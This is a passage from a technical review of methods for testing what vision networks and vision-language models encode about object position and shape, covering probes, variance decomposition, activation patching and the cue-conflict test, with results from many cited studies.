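With plain squares, background colour has a larger share than the square's colour in all three networks. With rendered objects, the order reverses for AlexNet and VGG, while the two colours are about equal for Places. Aubry and Russell suggest that background colour is more informative about the type of scene and object colour about the type of object, which fits what each network learned to classify. The amount of background may also matter. They describe the square as half the image size, and if that refers to its sides, the background filled three quarters of the picture. The ranking for squares therefore doesn't predict the ranking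 for rendered chairs and cars, but background colour matters more in Places than in the other two networks with both kinds of image.

The pattern across layers was more stable. For rendered objects, the share of viewpoint in AlexNet (averaged over experiments on rotation, position and scale) fell from 26.4% in pool5 to 15.6% in fc7, while the share of style rose from 28.2% to 49.4%. The trend was weaker for photographs of 80 objects from 41 directions, where the share of rotation fell from 35.4% to 29.5%.

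Aubry and Russell also estimated the orientation of chairs in photographs by finding the rendered view with the most similar features. The estimate was within 20 degrees for 60% of the photographs with pool5 features, but for only 26% with fc7. This agrees with the drop in viewpoint's share, but doesn't show that fc7 has lost the orientation. The factor with the largest share dominates a search for the most similar features, and in fc7 that factor is style, so a method that isolates orientation might still recover it.

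Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, applied the same averaging to the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of encoders, on image sets that included dSprites. Their score is one minus the remainder's share, calculated after discarding directions in the features that don't help to tell the factor values apart and rescaling the rest to equal variance. The pretrained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and the random baseline between 0.12 and 0.42. Encoders with higher scores also did better on a test in which linear classifiers learned each factor from 10% of the combinations and then had to recognise it in unseen ones. That makes sense, because if the features for a red square are roughly a "red" part plus a "square" part, a classifier that has learned red from other shapes should also work on squares.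 However, the result is a correlation across models, so better encoders may simply do better on both measures.

A large share therefore supports the claim that a factor dominates the features on a given set of images, and a small remainder supports the claim that the factors contribute separately. A small share is not evidence that the factor is missing from the features.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests directly whether a factor can be recovered. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term and gave the standard form for a factor with separate classes, such as shape. The probe computes a score *w·h + b* for each class, with different weights for each, and converts the scores into probabilities:

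*P(class c) = exp(w_c·h + b_c) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j)*

If the scores for circle, square and triangle are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Fitting means choosing the weights that minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *P(correct class)* over the training images. This image adds 0.41 to the total if it shows a circle and 2.41 if it shows a triangle. The problem is convex, so the fitting procedure can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The model stays frozen because otherwise it could learn the factor during the test. Researchers usually report the percentage of new images that the probe misclassifies.

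Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to many layers of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block they measured, 51% about three quarters of the way through and 31% at the last block. Layers can't add information about the image, so the pixels already contain everything the last block does, but later layers make it easier to extract with a weighted sum. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that a weighted sum can't extract the information, which may still be present.

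Early layers can have millions of features, and a probe on all of them would take gigabytes of storage and could easily overfit the training images. For ResNet-50, the researchers therefore averaged each feature map over the whole image. This is reasonable for object classes but risky for position, because the pattern in a feature map moves with the object and the average barely changes. Averaging first may therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that the layer doesn't encode position.

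For a coordinate, the probe predicts a number instead of a class. A common choice is ridge regression, which minimises

*Σ_i (x_i − w·h_i − b)² + α‖w‖²*

where *x_i* is the true coordinate in image *i*. The second term penalises large weights, which helps when there are many features and not many images. Its strength *α* is up to the researcher, and a poor choice can make a good representation look bad.

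The usual score is *R² = 1 − Σ(x_i − x̂_i)² / Σ(x_i − x̄)²*, computed on new images, where *x_i* is the true coordinate, *x̂_i* the prediction and *x̄* the average coordinate. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For the same error in pixels, the score is higher when the objects' positions are more spread out. If their centres are spread evenly over 150 pixels, a typical error of about 15 pixels gives an *R²* of 0.88. If they are spread evenly over 60 pixels, the same error gives 0.25. Reporting the error in pixels as well avoids this confusion.

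Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fitted probes of this type to DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. Their generator draws scenes with four people and two animals in two visual styles. Each figure has a horizontal position and a depth, which makes 12 coordinates per scene. For each style, they fitted the probes on 5,000 images and tested them on another 5,000, using the 768 numbers the model produces to summarise each image. The average *R²* was 0.88. An untrained copy of the network reached 0.33, or 0.66 with a better choice of *α*, so a score is evidence about training only when compared with a baseline.

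Probes can also show where in a model a factor is easiest to read. *Sophon* (2026) tested DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SigLIP, which learned from images with captions. In generated scenes, linear probes classified spatial directions such as left and right with about 85% accuracy. Spatial information was concentrated in the middle layers (11 to 20), but object class in ResNet-50 was easiest to read at the end of the network. A researcher who probes only the final layer could miss much of what a model encodes about position.

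A successful probe shows only that the factor can be recovered, and only on images of the type it was tested on.

### Regressing the output on the factors

The analysis can also run in the opposite direction, with the factors as inputs and the model's output as the quantity to predict. Galella and colleagues did this with the MAPS generator. For the objects in 100 of its classes, they drew the settings for the 5,000 images per object from a Latin hypercube over all nine factors. They ran 20 ImageNet networks on the images and recorded the margin

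*y = z_c − max_{i≠c} z_i*

where *z_c* is the network's raw score for the correct class and the second term is the score of its strongest rival. A positive margin means that the network is right, and the size shows how clear the decision was. A change that raises all scores equally, and so doesn't affect the decision, leaves the margin unchanged.

For each pair of network and object, they then fitted *y ≈ β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + …*, where the *θ*s are the factor values. Angles that wrap around, such as the camera's direction around the object, enter as a sine and a cosine, so that 359 degrees counts as close to 1 degree. The factors and the margin are each measured in their own standard deviations, so a coefficient of −0.5 for distance would mean that moving the camera one standard deviation farther away lowers the margin by half a standard deviation.

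A second regression added squares and products of the factors. The squares matter for a factor such as camera elevation. If the margin is highest when the camera views an object from the side and falls equally as the camera moves towards the top or the bottom, the best straight line is flat, so a regression with only linear terms would miss the effect.

Camera distance had the largest linear coefficient, and greater distance lowered the margin. Elevation had a strong quadratic effect, and margins fell at very low and very high angles. Distance and elevation were among the three strongest factors in every network, whatever its accuracy on ImageNet, whereas the direction and power of the light mattered less. Galella and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet, which presumably has few photographs from such distances and angles. A simpler explanation for the effect of distance is the object's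 size in the image. The camera moved between 1 and 8 units from the object, so an object 200 pixels wide at the near end would be roughly 25 pixels wide at the far end, which may not leave enough detail to recognise it. A narrower range of distances would also have produced a smaller coefficient, so the ranking of the factors depends partly on the chosen ranges.

Comparisons between networks are safer, because all of them processed the same images. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, the two networks that responded differently to the strawberry, have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (69.76% and 69.78%) and similar average accuracy on MAPS, but across all the objects they differed markedly in their sensitivity to the background's saturation and the light's power. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, had a profile closer to the transformers than to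 older convolutional networks. However, each margin is scaled by its own standard deviation, so a network whose margin hardly varies can have the same coefficients as one whose margin varies widely.

Because the generator sets the factors independently, a coefficient clearly different from zero is evidence that the factor affects the model's decision. The regression uses only the factors and the model's decisions, so it can't show which layer produces the effect.

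### Copying activations between matched pairs

To find out which features the model uses, researchers can change them during a run and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they run the model on both images of a matched pair, copy some of the activations (the numbers computed at a given layer) from one run into the other, and then run the remaining layers.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used this to trace how a VLM gets from an image to an answer. The language model in a VLM receives tokens for parts of the image, followed by tokens for the words of the question. Each token has a list of numbers, which every layer updates with information from earlier tokens, and the model produces its answer from the last token's list. The last token can therefore get visual information directly from the image tokens,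 or from the question tokens after they have picked it up.

The researchers generated three sets of 400 images, each showing coloured shapes in a three-by-three grid on a white background. In the recognition and localisation sets, a single shape appears above, below, left or right of the centre, and the model has to name the shape or its position. The relations set adds a second shape in the middle, and the model has to identify where one shape is relative to the other. The images come in pairs that differ only in what the question is about, because patching copies everything that differs between the two runs. In a recognition pair, for example, the shape changes while its colour and position stay the same.

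Suppose the original image shows a circle and its partner a square. After patching, the shift towards the partner's answer is

*score = (P_patched − P_original) / (P_partner − P_original)*

where each *P* is the probability that the model gives to "square". If it is 0.02 for the circle, 0.98 for the square and 0.74 for the circle with patched activations, the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means that the copied activations made no difference, and 1 means that they were enough to produce the partner's answer in full.

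In one experiment, Salazar and colleagues replaced the question's tokens at all layers at once, so that the image tokens indicated one answer and the question's tokens indicated the other. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B, the main model, gave the answer indicated by the question's tokens. The natural images are photographs, plus some rendered scenes in the relations task.

| Task | Generated shapes | Natural images |
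|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0% | 3.3% |
| Relations | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Localisation | 0% | 89.9% |

For recognition, the last token evidently gets the answer from the image tokens. For relations, patching one layer at a time showed the information moving to the question's tokens in the middle layers. After that point, changing the image tokens no longer affected the answer. InternVL3.5 and two larger versions of Qwen3-VL showed the same overall pattern. LLaVA-1.5 differed in that it also used the question's tokens to localise generated shapes.

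The wording of the task can also change the route. When the recognition prompt listed the possible answers, Qwen began to draw on the question's tokens. Paraphrasing the question without such a list made no difference.

The reversal for localisation is harder to interpret. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a natural scene the model must first find the object among others. But the image pairs also differ, because a single shape moves in the generated pairs, whereas the team flipped each photograph whole, which moves everything in it. The model's answers on the generated set are also less secure than the reported accuracy of 100% suggests, because that accuracy was calculated using only the words "top", "bottom", "left" and "right". When the model could choose any word, its first choice was "center" for 184 of the 400 images, none of which had a shape there.

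If patching changes the model's answer, the copied activations carry information that the later layers use, at least in that run. This result doesn't show which of the copied numbers matter or how they represent the shape.

### Presence, organisation and use

These methods test different properties, and a model can have one without the others. Suppose position and colour vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and a model has only two features, one equal to a tenth of the position and the other equal to ten times the colour. A probe can recover the position perfectly, but position accounts for only 0.01% of the features' total variance. The next layer's answer can still depend entirely on position, if that layer gives the first feature a large weight, or not depend on position at all.

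In real encoders, too, position can be easy to recover while accounting for only a modest part of the variation in the features. Kutluozen and colleagues also reversed their probe to predict DINOv3's features from the 12 coordinates. The *R²* was 0.18, compared with 0.88 in the usual direction. The reversed score could not have reached 1, because 12 coordinates can account for at most 12 directions in the features. In one of the two styles, the highest possible score was 0.61, and the model reached about a third of it. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model they tested, the ordinary probe's score rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the reversed probe's fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Whether position seems to become more or less prominent in larger models therefore depends on which probe is used.

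The reversed probe assumes that the features change in a straight line as an object moves, so it gives a low score when the model encodes position along a curve. Variance decomposition doesn't have this problem, because it computes a separate average for every position.

The experiments on VLMs also show that a model can encode information without relying on it. In the recognition task with generated shapes, replacing the question's tokens never changed Qwen's answer. But when Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with random noise and inserted the question's tokens from a normal run, Qwen named the shape correctly every time. The question's tokens had encoded the shape, but the model didn't rely on them while the image tokens were intact.

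This also complicates a common test of whether a model uses a route, which is to block the route and see whether accuracy falls. Recognition stayed at 100% when the last token was prevented from reading the image tokens, although the patching results indicate that the model normally takes the answer from them. Evidently, it could switch to the question's tokens. If accuracy doesn't fall, the blocked route isn't necessary, but the model may still normally use it.

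A factor can affect a network's output without being encoded in its features. Increasing the camera distance lowered the margin of every network that Galella and colleagues tested, but that could happen in a network with no usable code for distance, because a smaller object provides less detail. Fitting a probe for distance to the same networks' features would show whether they encode it.

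## What have these tests shown about object position?

A model may encode where an object is, recognise the object wherever it appears, or correctly answer questions about its position, but none of these abilities guarantees the others. For example, a model that computed identical features for a cup on the left and a cup on the right would recognise the cup equally well in both places but could not report where it was. If the features differed, the model could in principle report the position, but it might fail to recognise the cup on one side if its training images had rarely shown cups there. The evidence on each ability comes from different experiments and mostly from different models.

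### Position in convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same weights at every location, which raises the question of whether its features carry any information about where in the image a pattern occurs. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested this on VGG16 and ResNet-152, both trained on ImageNet. They froze each network, resized the feature maps from five of its stages to the same grid, and trained a small readout, usually a single convolutional layer, to predict a map of position from them. In the simplest case, the correct map was a ramp that rises steadily from the left edge to the right. The ramp was the same for every image, so an image's content did not help predict it. The readout also used the same weights everywhere, so it could produce a ramp only if its input differed from place to place.

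The readout was trained on 10,533 photographs and tested on other photographs and on artificial images. Its score is the rank correlation between the predicted map and the ramp. A score of 1 means the order is perfect, and 0 means there is no relation.

| Input to the readout | Photographs | Plain black | Plain white | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
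| VGG16 features | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-152 features | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A plain image is the same on the left and the right, so the position information must come from the network. Islam and colleagues trace it to zero padding. A filter centred on a border pixel extends beyond the image, and most networks fill the missing places with zeros to keep the output the same size as the input.

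A one-dimensional example shows how these zeros can supply position. Take a row of six pixels that all have the value 1, and a filter that adds each pixel to its two neighbours. Without padding, every output is 3. With a zero beyond each end, applying the filter three times gives:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
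| Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Layer 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

After one layer, only the two end pixels stand out. After three, each pixel's value indicates its distance from the nearest end. Distinguishing left from right requires an asymmetric filter. A filter that copies the left neighbour produces 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 after one layer, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 after two, and so on. Adding up the outputs of five such layers gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is the position of each pixel. Trained filters are less regular, but any asymmetric filter lets the effect of the zeros spread inwards from one side. This also works for black images, because networks add constants at each layer that make the later maps differ from the zeros around them.

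The results by layer fit this account. With features from only one stage of VGG16, the score on photographs rose from 0.10 at the first stage to 0.66 at the fifth. Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered the score for all stages together from 0.74 to 0.38. This comparison is confounded because the network had learned its weights with padding, so removing it also disturbs the later features in other ways. The experiment also doesn't explain the remaining 0.38. Adding padding to the readout is a more direct test. When the readout received only the image, one ring of zeros raised its score from 0.01 to 0.27, and two rings raised it to 0.40.

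The training task matters too. A VGG network trained to label every pixel of a photograph scored 0.98, compared with 0.74 for the one trained to classify whole images.

These maps give the position of every point in the grid, whatever is there. To encode an object's position, a network also has to connect the point with the object. Kutluozen and colleagues came closer to testing this with probes that recovered the coordinates of people and animals from DINOv3's features.

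### Position in vision transformers

Vision transformers get position information from a code their designers supply for the patches, so they don't depend on padding. Researchers want to know how much of that code remains in the final features. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to predict a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates from its features. They used 100 microscope images of materials that look much the same in every direction, so that a probe couldn't rely on cues such as sky at the top. They repeated the test on random noise.

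| Model | Trained on | *R²*, microscope images | *R²*, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (small+) | images alone | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 (small) | images alone | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Masked autoencoder | images alone | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DeiT | images with class labels | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| ViT | images with class labels | 0.07 | −0.05 |

CLIP and DeiT may still encode position despite their low scores. Each probe learned from about 2.5% of the patches in an image, which at this image size is at most about 130 patches, fewer than the number of features in any of the models. A probe with more training data might recover the coordinates. The difference in training data also means the table can't be compared with the results for VGG16, where the readout learned from thousands of photographs.

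DINOv3's score is surprising because its position encoding conveys only how far apart two patches are. DINOv2 adds a learned code to each patch at the start, while DINOv3 uses a rotary encoding, applied at every layer. DINOv3's designers chose this partly to keep position from leaking into the features. But when Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single transformer layer to convert a fixed random input into coordinates, the layer succeeded whether it used rotary encoding or an added code. They suggest that the slowest rotations can carry position across the whole image. The borders may also help, since a patch in the first column has no patches to its left, which distinguishes it much as zero padding does in a convolutional network.

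The researchers removed both possibilities by giving DINOv2 a position encoding that depends only on distance and treats opposite edges of the image as adjacent. They then trained the model further to reproduce its original features. The *R²* on microscope images fell from 0.86 to −0.06, but the model labelled regions of photographs about as well as before. In the original model, setting the four features most correlated with position to zero had lowered the *R²* only to 0.84, so the position information is spread across many features.

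The encoding of position also changes with depth. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes a linear classifier fitted at every layer of a DINO model, on a million ImageNet images, to identify each patch's exact position. It reports that positional information becomes compressed across the layers. In DINOv2, Pawlowsky's team likewise found that single features correlate less with position in later layers, but the *R²* for all features together stayed roughly constant. Both results are consistent with later layers keeping the approximate position but losing the exact patch. In DINOv3, however, the single-feature correlations grew with depth.

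### Recognising an object after it moves

Convolution is equivariant, which means that when an object moves, its pattern in the feature maps moves too. People often assume that this also makes recognition invariant, so that the result is the same wherever the object appears. But in a network such as VGG16, the layers that classify the object have separate weights for every location in the final maps, so a pattern they have learned on the left is multiplied by different weights when it appears on the right.

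In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) tested whether networks could recognize objects in positions not used in training. They shrank digits, characters, clothes and rendered objects to 50 by 50 pixels and placed them on a black canvas of 224 by 224. During training, every item appeared at the middle of the left edge. The test used the same items all over the canvas, so only the change of position could cause errors. Of seven convolutional networks trained from random weights, only DenseNet-121 did well on most of the datasets, and AlexNet and VGG16 performed at chance. Pretraining on ImageNet classification improved all seven. It raised VGG16's accuracy on 26 handwritten letters from 5% (guessing would give 3.8%) to 84%.

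The likely reason is that ImageNet training uses random crops, which show the same objects in different places. To check, the researchers replaced ImageNet with letters scattered over the whole canvas. VGG16 then learned digits in only one location and recognised them elsewhere with 97% accuracy. In another version, they divided the canvas into nine areas and showed only two letters in each. The network recognised each letter only in its own area, and it didn't recognise new digits outside the location where it had learned them. The network therefore has to see the same classes in different places, because having examples in every part of the image was not enough.

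The network's design can achieve the same thing. When the researchers changed VGG16 to average each feature map over the whole image before classifying the object, it reached 98% without pretraining. ResNet-50 has this averaging step by default but still did poorly, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

Accuracy can also understate what a network has learned. One test began with networks that had learned to recognise rendered objects all over the canvas with at least 95% accuracy. After further training with the objects in one location, their accuracy over the whole canvas fell to about 80%. To see whether pretraining had produced invariance that later training damaged, Biscione and Bowers compared the features directly:

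*I = (T − U) / (1 − U)*

*T* is the average similarity between the features of the same item at two locations, and *U* is the average similarity between different items. If *T* is 0.9 and *U* is 0.8, *I* is only 0.5. The correction is needed because some untrained networks give nearly the same features for every image, so *T* alone would make them look invariant. Untrained networks mostly scored below 0.2. After training on one scattered dataset, they averaged 0.83 on datasets they had never seen, and the average dropped again after training at a single location.

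These experiments used small items on an empty canvas. *SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) instead tested recognition with 614 objects from 62 classes, cut from photographs and placed on 867 photographed backgrounds. One set of images varies the object's size from 1% to 100% of the image area, and another turns the object to 18 angles. The largest set has 479,184 images and places the object's centre at 441 locations. *SI-Score* reports a model's accuracy at each location as a percentage of its accuracy at its best location.

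Near the edges of the image, vision transformers kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks with similar ImageNet scores. A small version of CLIP was also less sensitive to location than a ResNet-50 that scored over 10 points higher on ImageNet. Part of the loss near the edges occurs simply because an object centred in a corner is three-quarters outside the image, but this affects all the models alike. Yung and colleagues suggest that zero padding may explain the gap between transformers and convolutional networks. This is plausible, since the zeros that provide information about position also alter the features of nearby objects. But the researchers didn't test a network without padding, and the two types of model differ in many other ways. Changing only ResNet-50's normalisation method also changed its sensitivity to location.

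All these models date from 2021 or earlier. In *CIVET*, Rizzoli and colleagues tested VLMs from 2024 for the same effect on their grid of 81 cells. LLaVA-NeXT 13B named an object's shape with 97% accuracy overall, but with 83% and 90% accuracy in the two top corners. In almost every cell of the bottom part, its accuracy was 100%. Each cell has 72 images, so an accuracy as low as 83% would rarely occur by chance alone.

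The result for sheen (whether a surface is matte or glossy) needs more caution. Accuracy was 64% overall, up to 81% near the centre and as low as 45% towards the corners. But only 48 images per cell show an object with a sheen. Even if the true accuracy were 64% everywhere, random variation could put the best of 81 cells near 80% and the worst near 47%. The better evidence that position matters is that the high values lie near the centre and the low ones towards the corners. Another VLM, Molmo 7B-O, recognised shapes with 100% accuracy, so dependence on position is not a general property of VLMs.

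### Answering questions about position

Rizzoli and colleagues also asked the models where the object was. They divided the grid into nine sections of nine cells, from "top left" to "bottom right", and listed the sections in shuffled order as the possible answers. To test relative position, they placed a yellow star and a yellow triangle in every possible pair of cells, which makes 6,480 scenes, and asked where one shape was relative to the other. The eight possible answers included "directly above" and "above left". CLIP can't produce text, so its answer was the option that best matched the image.

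| Model | Shape | Absolute position | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 11% | 13% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 98% | 42% | 24% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 97% | 47% | 38% |
| Molmo 7B-O | 100% | 62% | 24% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 99% | 61% | 46% |
| CLIP | 95% | 14% | 20% |

All five models identified the shape far more reliably than its position. With animals cut from photographs, the four models that answer in text scored between 37% and 53% on absolute position, so the simple shapes did not cause the difficulty with position.

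The scores for absolute position partly depend on how the researchers defined the sections. People who were asked the same question, using only a yellow star, were right 73% of the time. They divided the grid into three equal bands from top to bottom, but called only a narrow strip in the middle "center" from side to side. Someone who counted only the middle column of the nine as the center would give the expected answer in seven columns, and so score 78% even if they saw every position correctly. The scores of about 61% for Qwen2-VL and Molmo are therefore closer to human performance than they seem. These two models also rarely confused left with right or top with bottom.

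The baseline for relative position is too low. Of the 80 cells where the second object can be, 16 share a row or column with the first, so each of the four "directly" answers is correct in 5% of scenes on average, and each of the four diagonal answers in 20%. A model that always gave the same diagonal answer would therefore score 20%, which is what CLIP scored. CLIP's F1 score was 33% for "above left" and 0% for every other answer, the same as for a model that always answered "above left". F1 combines how often a model is right when it gives an answer with how often it gives that answer when it is correct. Molmo and LLaVA-NeXT 7B scored 24%, barely better than a constant answer. Qwen2-VL clearly did better than that, but its average F1 score on the four "directly" relations was only 18.5%.

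Molmo and LLaVA-NeXT use CLIP as their vision encoder, yet they identified absolute position much better than CLIP did. Either CLIP's features contain position information that comparing them with captions doesn't reveal, or the language model infers the position itself, for instance from the order in which it receives the image patches.

### Where a VLM gets the position from

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, studied which part of a VLM supplies this information. They tested Qwen2-VL in two sizes (2B and 7B), Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Pixtral 12B. The basic images show three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model completes a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". Other sets use coloured shapes, pictures of objects, and photographs joined into images of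 three objects. The Qwen models and Gemma correctly completed at least 98% of the sentences about squares, and Pixtral completed 55%.

The researchers first applied activation patching to the last token. For example, the original image might show red, green and blue squares, with a question about the left one, so the answer is red. In the other run, the squares have different colours, the question is about the right one, and the answer is black. In Qwen2-VL 7B, copying activations from the other run into the original run did not change the answer at layers up to 19. At layers 20 to 22, the answer became blue, the colour of the right square in the original image, and from layer 23 it became black. The model therefore determines which square the question is about before it retrieves the colour. All five models went through the same stages, at different layers.

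They then fitted linear probes to the image tokens entering the language model. The probes were trained on 90 images to classify tokens as belonging to the left, middle or right square, and they did this almost perfectly on 30 new images. When applied to the background, they labelled whole strips above and below each square with that square's position. Because the squares were always in the same places, a probe for the horizontal coordinate would produce the same strips, so this result alone doesn't show that the tokens encode the order of the squares.

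A further experiment separates the two explanations. The squares appeared in two layouts, one shifted left and one shifted right, so that the right square of one was in the same place as the left square of the other. A probe that used only the coordinate would have to guess for that place and could score at most 83%. The probe scored 81% on the features at the input of Gemma's vision encoder but above 99% in the middle layers, and Qwen2-VL reached the same level. Those layers must therefore encode the order of the squares. But a probe trained on one layout scored at most 10% on the other for Gemma and 60% for Qwen2-VL, so the layers also encode the coordinate.

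To test whether the model uses this information, Cui and colleagues took a second image with the two outer squares exchanged. They copied its right strip into the left strip of the original image and its left strip into the right. The colours stayed where they were, but each strip now carried the position information of the opposite side. Qwen2-VL 7B switched its answer to the colour on the wrong side. Exchanging only the tokens of the squares didn't reliably have this effect, so the background tokens carry position information that affects the answer.

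The last of these experiments removed the order information by replacing each square's tokens with those of a single square in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. The accuracy of Qwen2-VL 7B on squares fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing. Copying only the squares' tokens now changed the answer, in layers 11 to 20 of the language model. The language model can evidently build its own, weaker record of the order.

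Pixtral seems to rely on this second route alone, and Cui and colleagues suggest this may be why it did poorly. The form of the question must also matter, because on the joined photographs Pixtral scored 44% when it had to complete a sentence and 97% when it had to choose between two named objects.

The team also tried to correct errors on photographs from COCO, where the model had to identify, for example, whether a dog was to the left or right of a newspaper. An answer counted only if it was correct with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Adding the probes' weights to all the image tokens raised accuracy from 60% to 82% for Qwen2-VL 2B and from 53% to 72% for Gemma, while adding random directions raised it to only 65% and 57%. But these figures use the strength of addition that worked best for each image. When the team chose the strength using some of the errors and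 tested it on others, adding the probes' weights corrected 32% of Qwen2-VL 2B's left-right errors and 22% of Gemma's, compared with 16% and 17% for random directions. These tests included only 31 errors for Qwen2-VL 2B and 41 for Gemma.

It is also unclear why the correction works. As described, it adds the same numbers to every image token, which doesn't increase the difference between tokens on the left and tokens on the right. Weights from a left-right probe corrected about as many above-below errors as weights from an above-below probe (33% and 35%). Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses a shared code for order in both directions, but the correction could also be affecting the model more generally.

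Both studies tested Qwen2-VL 7B. It scored 46% on relative position in *CIVET*, 100% on the three squares and 96% on the COCO photographs. The difference is probably due to the answer options, since *CIVET* requires a choice among eight relations and counts "directly above" as wrong if the object is one cell to the side. The low *CIVET* score is therefore not good evidence that the model can't tell left from right. The newer Qwen3-VL 8B scored 100% on the squares and 98.6% on the photographs, so questions this simple no longer distinguish the better open models from one another. Neither study tested a closed commercial model.

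## What have they shown about object shape?

Two coordinates describe an object's position in an image, but researchers use the word "shape" for several properties. One is the silhouette, the outline that separates an object, such as a cat, from its surroundings. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define shape more broadly as all the contours that describe the object's three-dimensional form, including lines inside the silhouette, such as the edge of a leg in front of the body. They define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so that one patch of fur looks much like the next. Other studies focus on local contours, such as the tip of an ear, or on how the parts are arranged.

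Each meaning of shape requires its own test images. Painting a cat black keeps the silhouette and removes everything inside it. A line drawing keeps the inner contours but not the fur. Cutting a picture into squares and shuffling them keeps the fur and many local contours but breaks up the silhouette and the arrangement. The boundary between shape and texture also depends on scale. A single bottle has a shape, but Geirhos and colleagues count a picture full of bottles side by side as a texture. A model that responds to the curve of a bottle's neck could recognise both pictures, and whether that counts as using shape or texture depends on the definition.

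### Teaching small networks to prefer shape

From about the age of two, children tend to apply a new word to other objects of the same shape, rather than the same colour or material. Psychologists call this the shape bias. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, tested whether small networks could acquire it from a few controlled images. They generated polygons with random corners, gave each one a colour and a texture, and trained a convolutional network to give them names that depended only on shape. The network had two convolutional layers of five feature maps each and a layer of 25 units before the output.

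Each test trial had a reference object and three others, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. All the shapes, colours and textures were new to the network. The network's choice was the object whose features were most similar to those of the reference object. Random guessing would pick the shape match in 33% of trials. Untrained networks picked the shape match in 38% of trials, the colour match in 42% and the texture match in 20%. After training on 48 images, six examples of each of eight shapes, the networks picked the shape match in 75% of trials.

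When the names depended on colour instead, the networks learned to prefer colour, and from fewer examples. The experiment is therefore evidence that convolutional networks readily learn to use whichever property predicts the labels, not that they are inclined towards shape.

Feinman and Lake stored the texture in a fourth channel, separate from red, green and blue, because an untrained network already preferred shape when the texture was part of the colour image. Shape scores, like probe scores, therefore need to be compared with those of an untrained network.

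### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues asked which property large networks rely on after training on ordinary photographs. They started with 160 pictures of objects from 16 classes on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. Style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the textures of another, combined them into 1,280 images. In a cue-conflict image of this kind, a cat's contours might be covered in elephant skin. An answer of "cat" counts as a shape decision and "elephant" as a texture decision. The score is

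*shape bias = S / (S + T)*

where *S* is the number of shape decisions and *T* the number of texture decisions. All other answers are left out.

People viewed each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, scored far lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four had correctly recognised the original objects and textures, so unfamiliar source pictures can't explain the difference. The networks had also done much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but possibly only because those images look so unlike photographs. The cue-conflict images were meant to avoid this problem.

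The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original pictures, so the texture bias was not a fixed property of the architecture. Ordinary training may produce this bias because small details are enough to classify many photographs, so a network can classify them without using larger features. The researchers tested this with BagNets, networks in which each feature depends on only a small square of the image. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, the right class was among a BagNet's five highest-ranked classes for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 10% of repainted ones.

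These results shaped the debate for years, but they concern networks from 2012 to 2015. The score also has a weakness that applies to any model. Suppose two models classify 1,000 cue-conflict images:

| | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Other answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 600 | 200 | 25% |
| Model B | 200 | 200 | 600 | 50% |

Model B has twice the shape bias, but it recognised no more shapes than model A. It was only worse at recognising textures.

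### Taking the texture out of the background

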